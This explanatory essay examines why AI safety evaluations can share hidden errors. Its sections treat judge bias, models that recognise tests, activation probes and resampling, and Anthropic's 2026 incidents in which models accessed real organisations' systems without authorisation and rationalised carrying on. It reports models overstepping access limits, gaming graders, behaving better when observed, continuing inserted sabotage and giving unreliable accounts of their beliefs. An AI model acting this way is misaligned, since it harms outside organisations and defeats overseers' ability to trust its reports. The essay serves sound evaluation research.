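| Search 780 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance | Mythos Preview |
| Compare a draft of the assessment with staff discussions | Mythos Preview |

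Staff also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, so the assessment did not rest on models alone. But nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and the screening model influenced which ones staff saw. If Opus 4.7 classifies some kind of behaviour as normal, it will not flag it, and staff may never see it.

Anthropic reports that its two investigators generally agreed, and that switching investigators would never have reversed a significant difference between two models. Since both investigators are Claude models, their agreement falls near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. It makes it unlikely that a quirk of one investigator caused the results, but it is much weaker evidence against a quirk that Claude models share.

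The company acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might carry that model's biases, but doubted that these explained much of the new model's good results. It pointed to a test of self-preference in which a Claude model graded transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. A smaller Claude model had written all the transcripts, but the researchers told the grader that the author was either Claude or another company's model, and measured how much the label changed the grade. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference in any of four versions of the test. Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant preference, of at most 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

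The design of the test limits what it can detect. Write a grade as

grade = Q + S + L,

where Q is the grade a faultless judge would give, S is the effect of reasoning that the judge shares with other Claude models, and L is the effect of the label. The test subtracts the grades of the same transcripts under two labels, so Q and S cancel and only L remains. If every Claude model thinks it harmless to skip a confirmation step, the grader will excuse the omission under both labels and the measured preference will be zero. The result is good evidence against favouritism towards the name "Claude". It does not bear on shared reasoning, and shared reasoning is what Goel and colleagues found to matter in judges that had no label to go by. There is also a mismatch in the reassurance itself, because the model that scored adherence to the principles was Opus 4.7, the one with the measurable preference.

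Anthropic could measure S by giving the same control transcripts, with misconduct planted in known places, to Opus 4.7, judges from other companies and human experts. It could then count how often Opus 4.7 misses planted misconduct that Opus 4.8 would also excuse.

### A subject that recognises the test

Replacing the judges does nothing about an error that comes from the model under test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every behavioural test that it recognises will be wrong in the same direction. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *q* its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *p* its rate when it does not. A behavioural test then measures

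*aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

If a model deceives in 5% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten, it will deceive in 0.5% of tests. Ten teams with different scenarios and different judges could all report about 0.5%, and their agreement would look like successful triangulation.

Anthropic tested how easily Opus 4.8 can tell tests from real work by asking it, at the end of a transcript, how likely the conversation was to be synthetic. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from 89 real sessions by Anthropic employees. It had more trouble when the audit continued a real session with real software tools, though most of the text in those transcripts was real. This doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests, and it mentions the possibility of a test less often when it isn't asked directly. Its text may understate how often it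 considers this, since Anthropic found signs in its activations that it was thinking about a grader when it had written nothing about one.

To see whether recognition changes behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress recognition. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, on a sentence describing an AI in a simulated test and a matching one describing an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction that should represent "this is a test". They built two more directions, one for being monitored and one for acting differently when observed. Then they pushed the activations away from each direction while the model worked through 200 audit scenarios.

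Misaligned behaviour rose moderately with all three. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse, deception, omission of important facts, and reasoning that did not match the final answer. Behaviours that had been close to zero, such as power-seeking, stayed low.

Changing a model's activations can also damage the model, so the researchers repeated the procedure with directions unrelated to testing. One came from the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls also increased misbehaviour, though less than the real directions did. One control reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real directions did. All the interventions made the model's output worse. Of the three real directions, the one for monitoring did the most harm, and one control damaged the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of its chart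 of output quality.

Only the excess over the controls can count as an effect of evaluation awareness. That excess seems real but modest, and Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. The estimate could be too low, because a model may represent the idea of a test in ways that three directions do not capture. The researchers ran the experiment on an earlier snapshot of the model and without the realistic software tools. On this evidence, the behavioural tests share an error that makes the model look better than it is, by an uncertain amount.

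An evaluator can reduce this error by making tests more realistic or by measuring something other than behaviour in tests. For example, Anthropic monitors most of its staff's use of its models, and found Opus 4.8 trying to get around network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. However, the monitored use includes evaluations as well as ordinary work.

### What outside evaluators add

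Outside evaluators do not share a developer's incentives, and they may not share its assumptions. How much else they share depends on the tools and models they use. Meridian Labs and UK AISI tested Opus 4.8 on 346 scenarios with Petri, which Meridian now maintains. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as investigators, and both also served as judges, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 had the best results of any publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures.

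Using judges from three companies dilutes any bias towards Claude. If one judge favours Claude by 0.4 points, the average moves by only 0.13. But Anthropic published only the average, so readers can't check whether the Claude judge rated Claude models more highly than the other two did, which would be the most useful comparison. Anthropic also came up with the tool's general design, and the scenarios are entirely simulated, the kind Opus 4.8 recognises most easily.

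UK AISI also ran its own tests, in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. It found no spontaneous sabotage. When the testers inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt into the transcript, the model continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. Because these scenarios came from another team, they are better evidence than the Petri results against a mistake in Anthropic's own scenarios. But evaluation awareness could still have affected the results. The model said it might be in a test in 26.3% of the runs without an inserted attempt, and when asked, it could tell real transcripts from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. UK AISI advised caution for this reason.

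An outsider can also examine the developer's argument instead of repeating its measurements, and access matters most for this kind of check. In March, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered the claim that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The reviewers, who had seen non-public material, concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support the claim.

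Experts who read only the public version of such a report all rely on evidence the developer selected. A misleading selection can mislead all of them in the same way, however many there are.

A reviewer who can see what a company withholds from the public can tell readers whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. But even with full access, a reviewer who relies on a developer's results inherits any undetected error in the pipeline that produced them. To find such an error, the reviewer needs either the raw transcripts and the grading code or a new measurement.

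### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Shared errors can also mislead an evaluator even when every individual result is correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about a plan to let AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether their successors are safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment estimating the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

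Nobody can measure that probability directly, because doing so would mean giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to combine indirect evidence from honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and inspections of internal states. Each piece of evidence is uncertain, and the uncertainties are related. If researchers misjudge how they are related, the overall assessment will be wrong even if each paper described its own result and uncertainty correctly.

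Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents work. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 10%, and each study misses half of all schemers but never flags an honest model. If the studies err independently, ten clear results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.01%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes any schemer pass all ten studies, while each study on its own still misses half. The probability after ten clear results is then about 1.1%, roughly 100 times higher. As in the earlier calculation with two checks, testing each study separately would not reveal the difference.

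Measuring the correlation between every pair of studies may not reveal the dependence either, since Bowkis and colleagues note that three or more results can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Suppose three checks each fail on half of the difficult cases. The first two fail independently of each other, and the third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both work. Any two of the checks are then independent, but all three fail together in a quarter of the cases, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. The dependence can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that several studies had assumed no model would have.

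The argument applies to human research too, because human reviewers share biases and research teams share methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse. Copies of one agent share weights and training, they can produce more papers than people can read carefully, and training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but if an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, there may not be time to correct it.

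This paper is theoretical and has no experiments of its own. The results on correlated errors in language models support its premise about agents, but only for short questions with known answers. An assessor who knows about the problem could also overestimate the correlations and become too cautious, which has drawbacks but is less dangerous than underestimating them.

Most of the paper's proposals are for research that has not yet been done. One would test whether AI agents can correctly combine forecasts of related events, using events whose outcomes are known. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help, to measure the detection rate of each review method. A third would have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could check thoroughly. The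 paper also points to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Such a network can represent only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Selecting a small number of key papers would simplify the diagram, but readers would then have to trust whoever selected them.

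## Comparing what a model says, what it does and what its internals show

Evaluators who want instruments with unrelated errors can collect a different kind of evidence about the model, instead of adding another scenario or judge. They can record what the model says about itself, watch what it does, or read its internal activations.

| Kind of instrument | What it records | Typical errors | What it avoids |
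|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Answers to questions, and reasoning the model writes as it works | The model may not know why it acts, may leave out what it knows, or may repeat a self-description learned in training | Needs no staged chance to misbehave and no tool for decoding numbers |
| Behaviour | Replies and actions | The scenario may be unrepresentative, and different motives can produce the same action | Does not depend on the model's account of itself |
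| Activations | Internal numbers | The decoding tool may invent details, and what it finds may play no part in the decision | Can pick up content that the model never writes |

All three can still share an error, for example if they come from one unrealistic scenario or if the same language model classifies them.

### How researchers question a transcript

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The chain of thought is a self-report that is not shaped by questions about the model, but it does not include everything that influences the model.

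Researchers can also ask the model follow-up questions by cutting a saved transcript at some point, inserting a message from a human, and sampling the model's answer, as if someone had interrupted its work. The answer depends heavily on the wording. Anthropic found that the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

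Resampling turns a transcript into an experiment on behaviour. Researchers change one piece of evidence, let the model continue many times from that point, and compare how often it takes a given action:

effect = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript).

Editing a transcript and having the model continue from it can show what an action depends on, which reading a single transcript cannot. But the edit may look artificial, and the model may continue misbehaving simply because the transcript already contains misbehaviour.

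The simplest way to read activations is a probe, which measures how far they point in a direction associated with some concept, such as the "this is a test" direction that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces whole sentences instead. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two. The share of variation recovered is

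1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can help the reconstructor without being true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

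The researchers could not check directly whether a model suspected a test, so they checked whether the tool's readings varied as expected, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for measures of anxiety. The tool found suspicion of a test more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. That supports the tool's readings on average, but it doesn't show that any single description is accurate.

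### What 25 models said about themselves

Questionnaires are the easiest of these instruments to run. Earlier studies found that models' answers predicted their behaviour poorly, but those studies used human personality tests, whose traits may not fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether this mismatch explained the poor predictions. It used 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

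Of the 300 items, 240 asked how well a statement described the model. A factor analysis of these items kept 100 of them, in five groups:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers)

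The groups were very internally consistent, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and nearly identical in the first and last 15 runs. They also mostly remained when any one developer's models were removed. In a formal test of fit, five factors reproduced the full set of correlations poorly, so the case for the structure depends on replication.

Contreras then gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Three judge models rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. The table shows how strongly the resulting scores correlated across the 25 models.

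| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human and judge-model ratings of the models' behavior broadly agreed, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings caps these correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, which is still well above the observed average.

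Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Self-reports of verbosity were partly successful. Correcting for noise raises their correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.71, but the interval for the uncorrected figure includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12).

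The questionnaire's other 60 items each described a situation and offered four responses. They covered the same tendencies as the 240 statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The self-reports therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's standard for convergence even when compared only with each other.

On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. Suppose a single underlying trait explained all three scores, with correlations *a*, *b* and *c* between the trait and self-report, judges and people. Self-report and human ratings would then correlate at *ac*, which cannot be less than *ab* × *bc*, because *b*² is at most 1. That minimum is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The lower observed correlation suggests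 that the judges' ratings and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the link. With only 25 models, though, chance could explain the shortfall. If the pattern is real, an evaluator who validated a questionnaire against judge models would be relying on an error shared by both.

The average result is more certain than the result for any one factor, because the individual intervals are wide (−0.33 to 0.47 for boldness). None of the five factors concerns sabotage or deception, and the behaviour measured was chat replies. A questionnaire about deception might predict behaviour better, but someone would have to show that it predicts deceptive behaviour in particular. High internal consistency would not be enough to show this, as in Meyer and colleagues' study.

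### Grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4.8 was thinking about the graders that score its work in training, and got very different figures from the model's written reasoning and its activations. In one early episode, the model was adding a post to a business's social-media tool. Its reasoning listed what a grader would probably check, although nobody had mentioned grading.

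| Share of training episodes | Source | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% | Transcripts, summarised by Opus 4.7 | Speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that depart from the task's intent |
| About 5% | Activations | Any awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentions |
| About 0.5% | Activations | Adapting to exploit the grader, including in episodes whose prompts mention grading |

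The 5% figure includes harmless awareness and leaves out every episode in which the model wrote about the grader, while the 0.1% figure covers only speculation at odds with the task. The fiftyfold gap between them therefore doesn't mean that the written reasoning shows only a fiftieth of the problem. The 0.5% figure is a closer match for the 0.1%, which suggests a gap of about five times, but even that comparison mixes different samples, classifiers and rules about prompts.

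The activation figures could be too low or too high. Anthropic decoded activations at 50 random tokens (word fragments) in each episode and had a Claude model classify the descriptions. If Opus 4.8 represented a grader internally at 1% of the tokens, a sample of 50 would miss this in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of such episodes. But if one flagged description is enough to count an episode, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of episodes even if the model never represented a grader. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the grader awareness is not merely an artifact of the tool, but Anthropic doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. Control cases in which grading is irrelevant would show how many flags are false.

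Taken at face value, the 0.1% means the model occasionally wrote openly about pleasing a grader at the expense of the task. The 5% means someone who reads only the text would miss many episodes in which the model's activations represented a grader. Most of these may be harmless, since a grader really was scoring the work and taking it into account isn't necessarily cheating. The 0.5% is the most worrying of the activation figures, although Anthropic thinks many of those cases may be benign too. All the figures describe training, not the finished model.

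Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than earlier models overall, so its behaviour gave no sign of a growing problem. But Mythos Preview's review of the draft assessment pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

A later model showed hidden grader awareness more often, but in coding environments prone to grader hacking. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's next system card, the model's activations showed this awareness in about 24% of training episodes in those environments, and exploitative awareness in 6%. The different mix of tasks may explain some or all of the increase from 5%.

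### Two explanations of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic said the models had therefore believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

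The evidence for this explanation came mainly from the models' stated reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model also thought this for most of its run, then recognised a real company and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 fitted the explanation less well, because it recognised that its target was real but carried on.

By the end of August, Anthropic was less sure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the main alignment failures, but left open how far the models had realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

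In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now said that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task even when this could cause harm. The detailed analysis covers the three original incidents. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of a fourth, which its first search of the transcripts missed. The simulation explanation fits that incident even less well, because the model involved, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, never described its surroundings as simulated.

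### Testing a stated belief

Anthropic tested two predictions of the explanation that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed the internet was simulated. If that were true, the model should have had trouble recognising real systems, and better evidence should have changed its actions.

A closer reading of the transcript showed that the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the rest it ignored the question. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model only volunteered opinions. But neglecting the question would not explain why the original model called the evidence simulated for 72% of its actions.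 Mythos 5 could recognise real evidence, but the earlier part of the transcript changed how it interpreted that evidence.

The model's answers to follow-up questions were less stable. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. The share later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software summarized the model's working record for the second time, which suggests that the answers depended on more than the evidence. Telling the model that operators would not read its answer raised the rate from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. These answers show that at least some of its statements were not honest reports of a settled belief, but they can't show which ones.

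Resampling tested whether the professed belief mattered. The table gives the share of continuations in which each model carried on with the unauthorised activity. For the internal research model, the continuations start where it had originally stopped.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
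| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is real | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Real company made to look fictitious | 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that starts by stating that the target is real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is an established business | 67% |
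| Opus 4.7 | Banner on the system forbidding access | 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The stronger signs raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed its actions. This is the best evidence against the July explanation. The outright statement did change its actions, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of the situation had some influence, but only certainty was enough to stop it. A model that goes ahead unless it is certain it will do harm is reckless, even if its doubts are sincere.

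Habit may also have played a part. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could use, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two models.

### What changed for the other two models

In July, Anthropic treated the internal research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign and noted that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. But when resampled from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, which shows that a single transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 120 actions about 49% of the time (1 − 0.945¹²).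 If its decisions are strongly correlated, however, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The internal research model's errors looked more sincere than those of Mythos 5 because it had investigated its surroundings at length. It judged 31% of the evidence from that investigation to be real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. When questioned, it always admitted some bias. If the instructions offered a way to stop without penalty, it also gave up the task in every continuation within four turns of losing its original target.

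With Opus 4.7, self-report and resampling pointed to the same cause. In 89% of answers the model said its target was a real company, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. So evidence that the company was real made no difference, while evidence that access was forbidden did. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them. That question hinted strongly at the right answer, so the concession is poor evidence of what the model thought earlier.

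### How much weight each method can bear

Anthropic says it trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. But stated reasoning had misled it in July. The resampling results are stronger on whether a belief caused an action, because resampling is the only one of these methods in which researchers change the evidence and observe what the model then does.

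They also depend less on the accuracy of the grader. If a grader detects a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, a true rate *p* appears as *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. The difference between two conditions then appears as

(*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

A grader with the same error rates in both conditions can shrink or hide a difference between them, but it can't create one. A hidden difference is a concern here because the main result for Mythos 5 was a lack of change. However, the rate fell to zero after the outright statement, so the procedure could detect a large effect. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since its staff couldn't check every verdict by hand.

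The activation evidence is much weaker. Mythos 5's text called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and the verbaliser produced a "this is real" signal for 44 of them (19%). That signal might reveal a hidden doubt, or the activations might only have recorded features of a real web page that the model had just read. A second tool found internal traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable text.

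Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were rationalising. It found them in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was writing. The internal research model showed a stable signal in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. It showed none in the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference means little if the second group was small. With 15 answers, for instance, a true rate of 5% would produce no signals about half the time.

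The methods therefore gave different results on how closely the models' words reflected their internal states. For Mythos 5, activations and contradictory answers both raised doubts about the certainty it claimed, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The internal research model's activations mostly matched its stated reasoning, even though the comparison with a fresh copy showed that the reasoning was biased, so a model can accurately report a biased conclusion. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

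Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 new simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model expressed the belief, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The simulations are useful for comparing models, but they can't show whether a model that wrongly calls a situation fake believes it or is making an excuse.

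Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, which used language models to grade the answers and a Claude model to simulate some of the surroundings. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read the reasoning, but they can't inspect the activations. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend, with access to more transcripts and to staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its October publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a separate project based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

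## Finding the faulty stage when instruments disagree

When two instruments disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show what. Suppose one team finds that the office agent from the earlier examples deceives its user in 5% of episodes, and another team finds 25%. The second team's judge model may be treating harmless omissions as lies, or the first team's scenarios may have been so artificial that the agent recognised a test. Either explanation would account for the gap. With only two instruments, the teams also have no wider pattern of correlations to check, like the one that exposed the reversed scale.

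The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has observable consequences only in combination with other hypotheses and background beliefs, so when a prediction fails, scientists can blame any of them. Similarly, "this agent rarely deceives" predicts a low score only if the scenario, scaffold, log, parser, grader and statistics all work. When two instruments with these six stages disagree, the evaluator has twelve stages to check, and the teams may also have defined deception differently.

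### Good instruments and correct results

When instruments disagree, trusting the better one requires deciding which one is better. In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins argued that this leads to a circle, the experimenters' regress: scientists need a good instrument to get the correct result, but they need to know the correct result to tell whether the instrument is good. His main example was a dispute over gravity waves, which the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting. Six other experiments found none, and nobody could say in advance what a working detector should show. Collins concluded that scientists end such disputes by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part.

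In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replies that calibration can break the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how Weber's critics did this. They sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the output. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs with one another, and ran Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data without finding any waves.

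Collins objects that a substitute signal gives no independent reason to trust the detector. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes the dispute as being over whether calibration can validate a result without an agreement from outside the experiment. Calibrating with an acoustic pulse does assume that the detector responds to gravity waves as it does to pulses, but this is a much narrower assumption than that the detector works, and physicists can test parts of it. For instance, Weber's critics searched separately for pulses longer than they had expected.

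This reply works better for some stages of an AI evaluation than for others. Anyone can check the parser by reading a transcript to see which answer it should have extracted. But calibrating a test for scheming requires a substitute for the correct answer, because nobody can look up whether a model is scheming.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues more broadly that different methods usually disagree and that scientists have no systematic way to combine the results. The results may contradict each other, or they may be in different "languages", like a questionnaire score and a percentage of deceptive episodes, which can be compared only with further assumptions. For example, doctors' experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it could travel through the air. Health authorities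 had to choose masks anyway, and British guidance appealed to a "balance of evidence" without specifying how to weigh it. Stegenga calls robustness, meaning agreement among independent methods, "worse than useless" in such cases.

*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) argues that robustness still matters as an aim of inquiry. This fits AI evaluation well, because evaluators can test the parts of their instruments separately. An evaluator can send the same transcript through two graders as often as necessary, whereas researchers can't ethically run well-controlled influenza experiments on people.

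An evaluator who debugs until two scores match could miss remaining errors. Einstein and the physicist de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in a measurement of the electron once their value matched their theory, and later measurements contradicted that value. A repair should therefore pass tests other than producing the expected number.

Researchers can also give up too early by attributing a disagreement to context. Suppose most methods show that cells take about 10 milliseconds to reabsorb a chemical signal, but one method gives 1 millisecond. Repeating the experiments confirms both figures, so a biologist might conclude that reabsorption time depends on the conditions. But the second method may measure how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells, and its users may assume, without saying so, that the chemical leaves only by reabsorption. The 1 millisecond figure would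 then be an accurate measure of how long the chemical takes to leave the gap, mislabeled as reabsorption time.

Evaluators are prone to this mistake because models' behaviour does vary with context. The two teams could easily agree that the office agent is more deceptive in one set of scenarios than in the other. If that explanation is right, the gap should remain when one grader scores both sets of transcripts.

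### Isolating a stage

Control cases are usually the easiest place to start. The evaluator writes some transcripts in which the agent plainly admits its mistake and some in which it plainly lies, then runs them through the instrument. Honest transcripts reveal false alarms, and deceptive ones reveal misses. The evaluator needs both kinds, because a grader that never flags anything would make no errors on the honest transcripts. If *n* honest controls produce no flags, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 controls without a flag would put that limit at about 1%.

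An evaluator can also insert a control partway through. If the evaluator feeds the parser a log with known contents and gets the right score, the parser and later stages work for that kind of input, and the fault is probably earlier. Halving the list of suspect stages with each check lets the evaluator find a single fault among six in at most three checks. The known answers must not come from the rival instrument. Stegenga cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, after which agreement between them is no longer independent evidence.

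The next procedure is to swap one stage and hold the rest fixed. Suppose each team's grader scores both teams' transcripts:

| | First team's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| First team's transcripts | 5% | 23% |
| Second team's transcripts | 6% | 25% |

Changing the grader adds 18 or 19 points, depending on the transcripts, and changing the transcripts adds 1 or 2, depending on the grader. The averages, 18.5 and 1.5, add up to the full gap of 20 points. (Averaging over the possible orders of change is called a Shapley decomposition.) The difference between the graders explains nearly all of the disagreement, and differences in the agent's behavior between the two sets of scenarios explain very little. The table doesn't show which grader is right, and finding out requires both graders to score control cases.

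An evaluator can also have someone write new code to recompute the score from the raw records. Ideally this person hasn't seen the original program, since they may otherwise copy its mistakes. Recomputing the score can expose faults in the parser, the grading rules and the statistics, but not a missing scenario file.

Finally, the evaluator can test the checks by planting faults, a technique that software engineers call mutation testing. A colleague deletes a scenario file, cuts off some transcripts or reverses a scale, and the evaluator counts how many faults the usual checks detect. If the checks detect 15 of 20, their estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. This estimate applies to faults like the planted ones, so a team that plants only the faults it can imagine may overestimate its chances of finding others.

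### A robot that never moved

Jiang's audit of VLA-Arena, from November 2026, uses nearly all of these procedures. VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its scoring code adds "cost" for unsafe events such as knocking over an object, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model. In July 2026 the maintainers rewrote the code and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. Jiang checked whether the two versions ranked models differently and found that they did in some cases. The cost that the older version assigned to falls also varied so strangely that Jiang examined it separately.

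The control case was a robot that stood still, so any fall it appeared to cause had to be an error.

| Objects | Trials | "Fallen" under the older code | "Fallen" under the newer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots, in scenes with moving obstacles | 1,560 | 1,352 (86.7%) | 0 |
| Mugs, in the same scenes | 1,560 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects in scenes with static obstacles | 1,950 | 1,950 (100%) | 0 |
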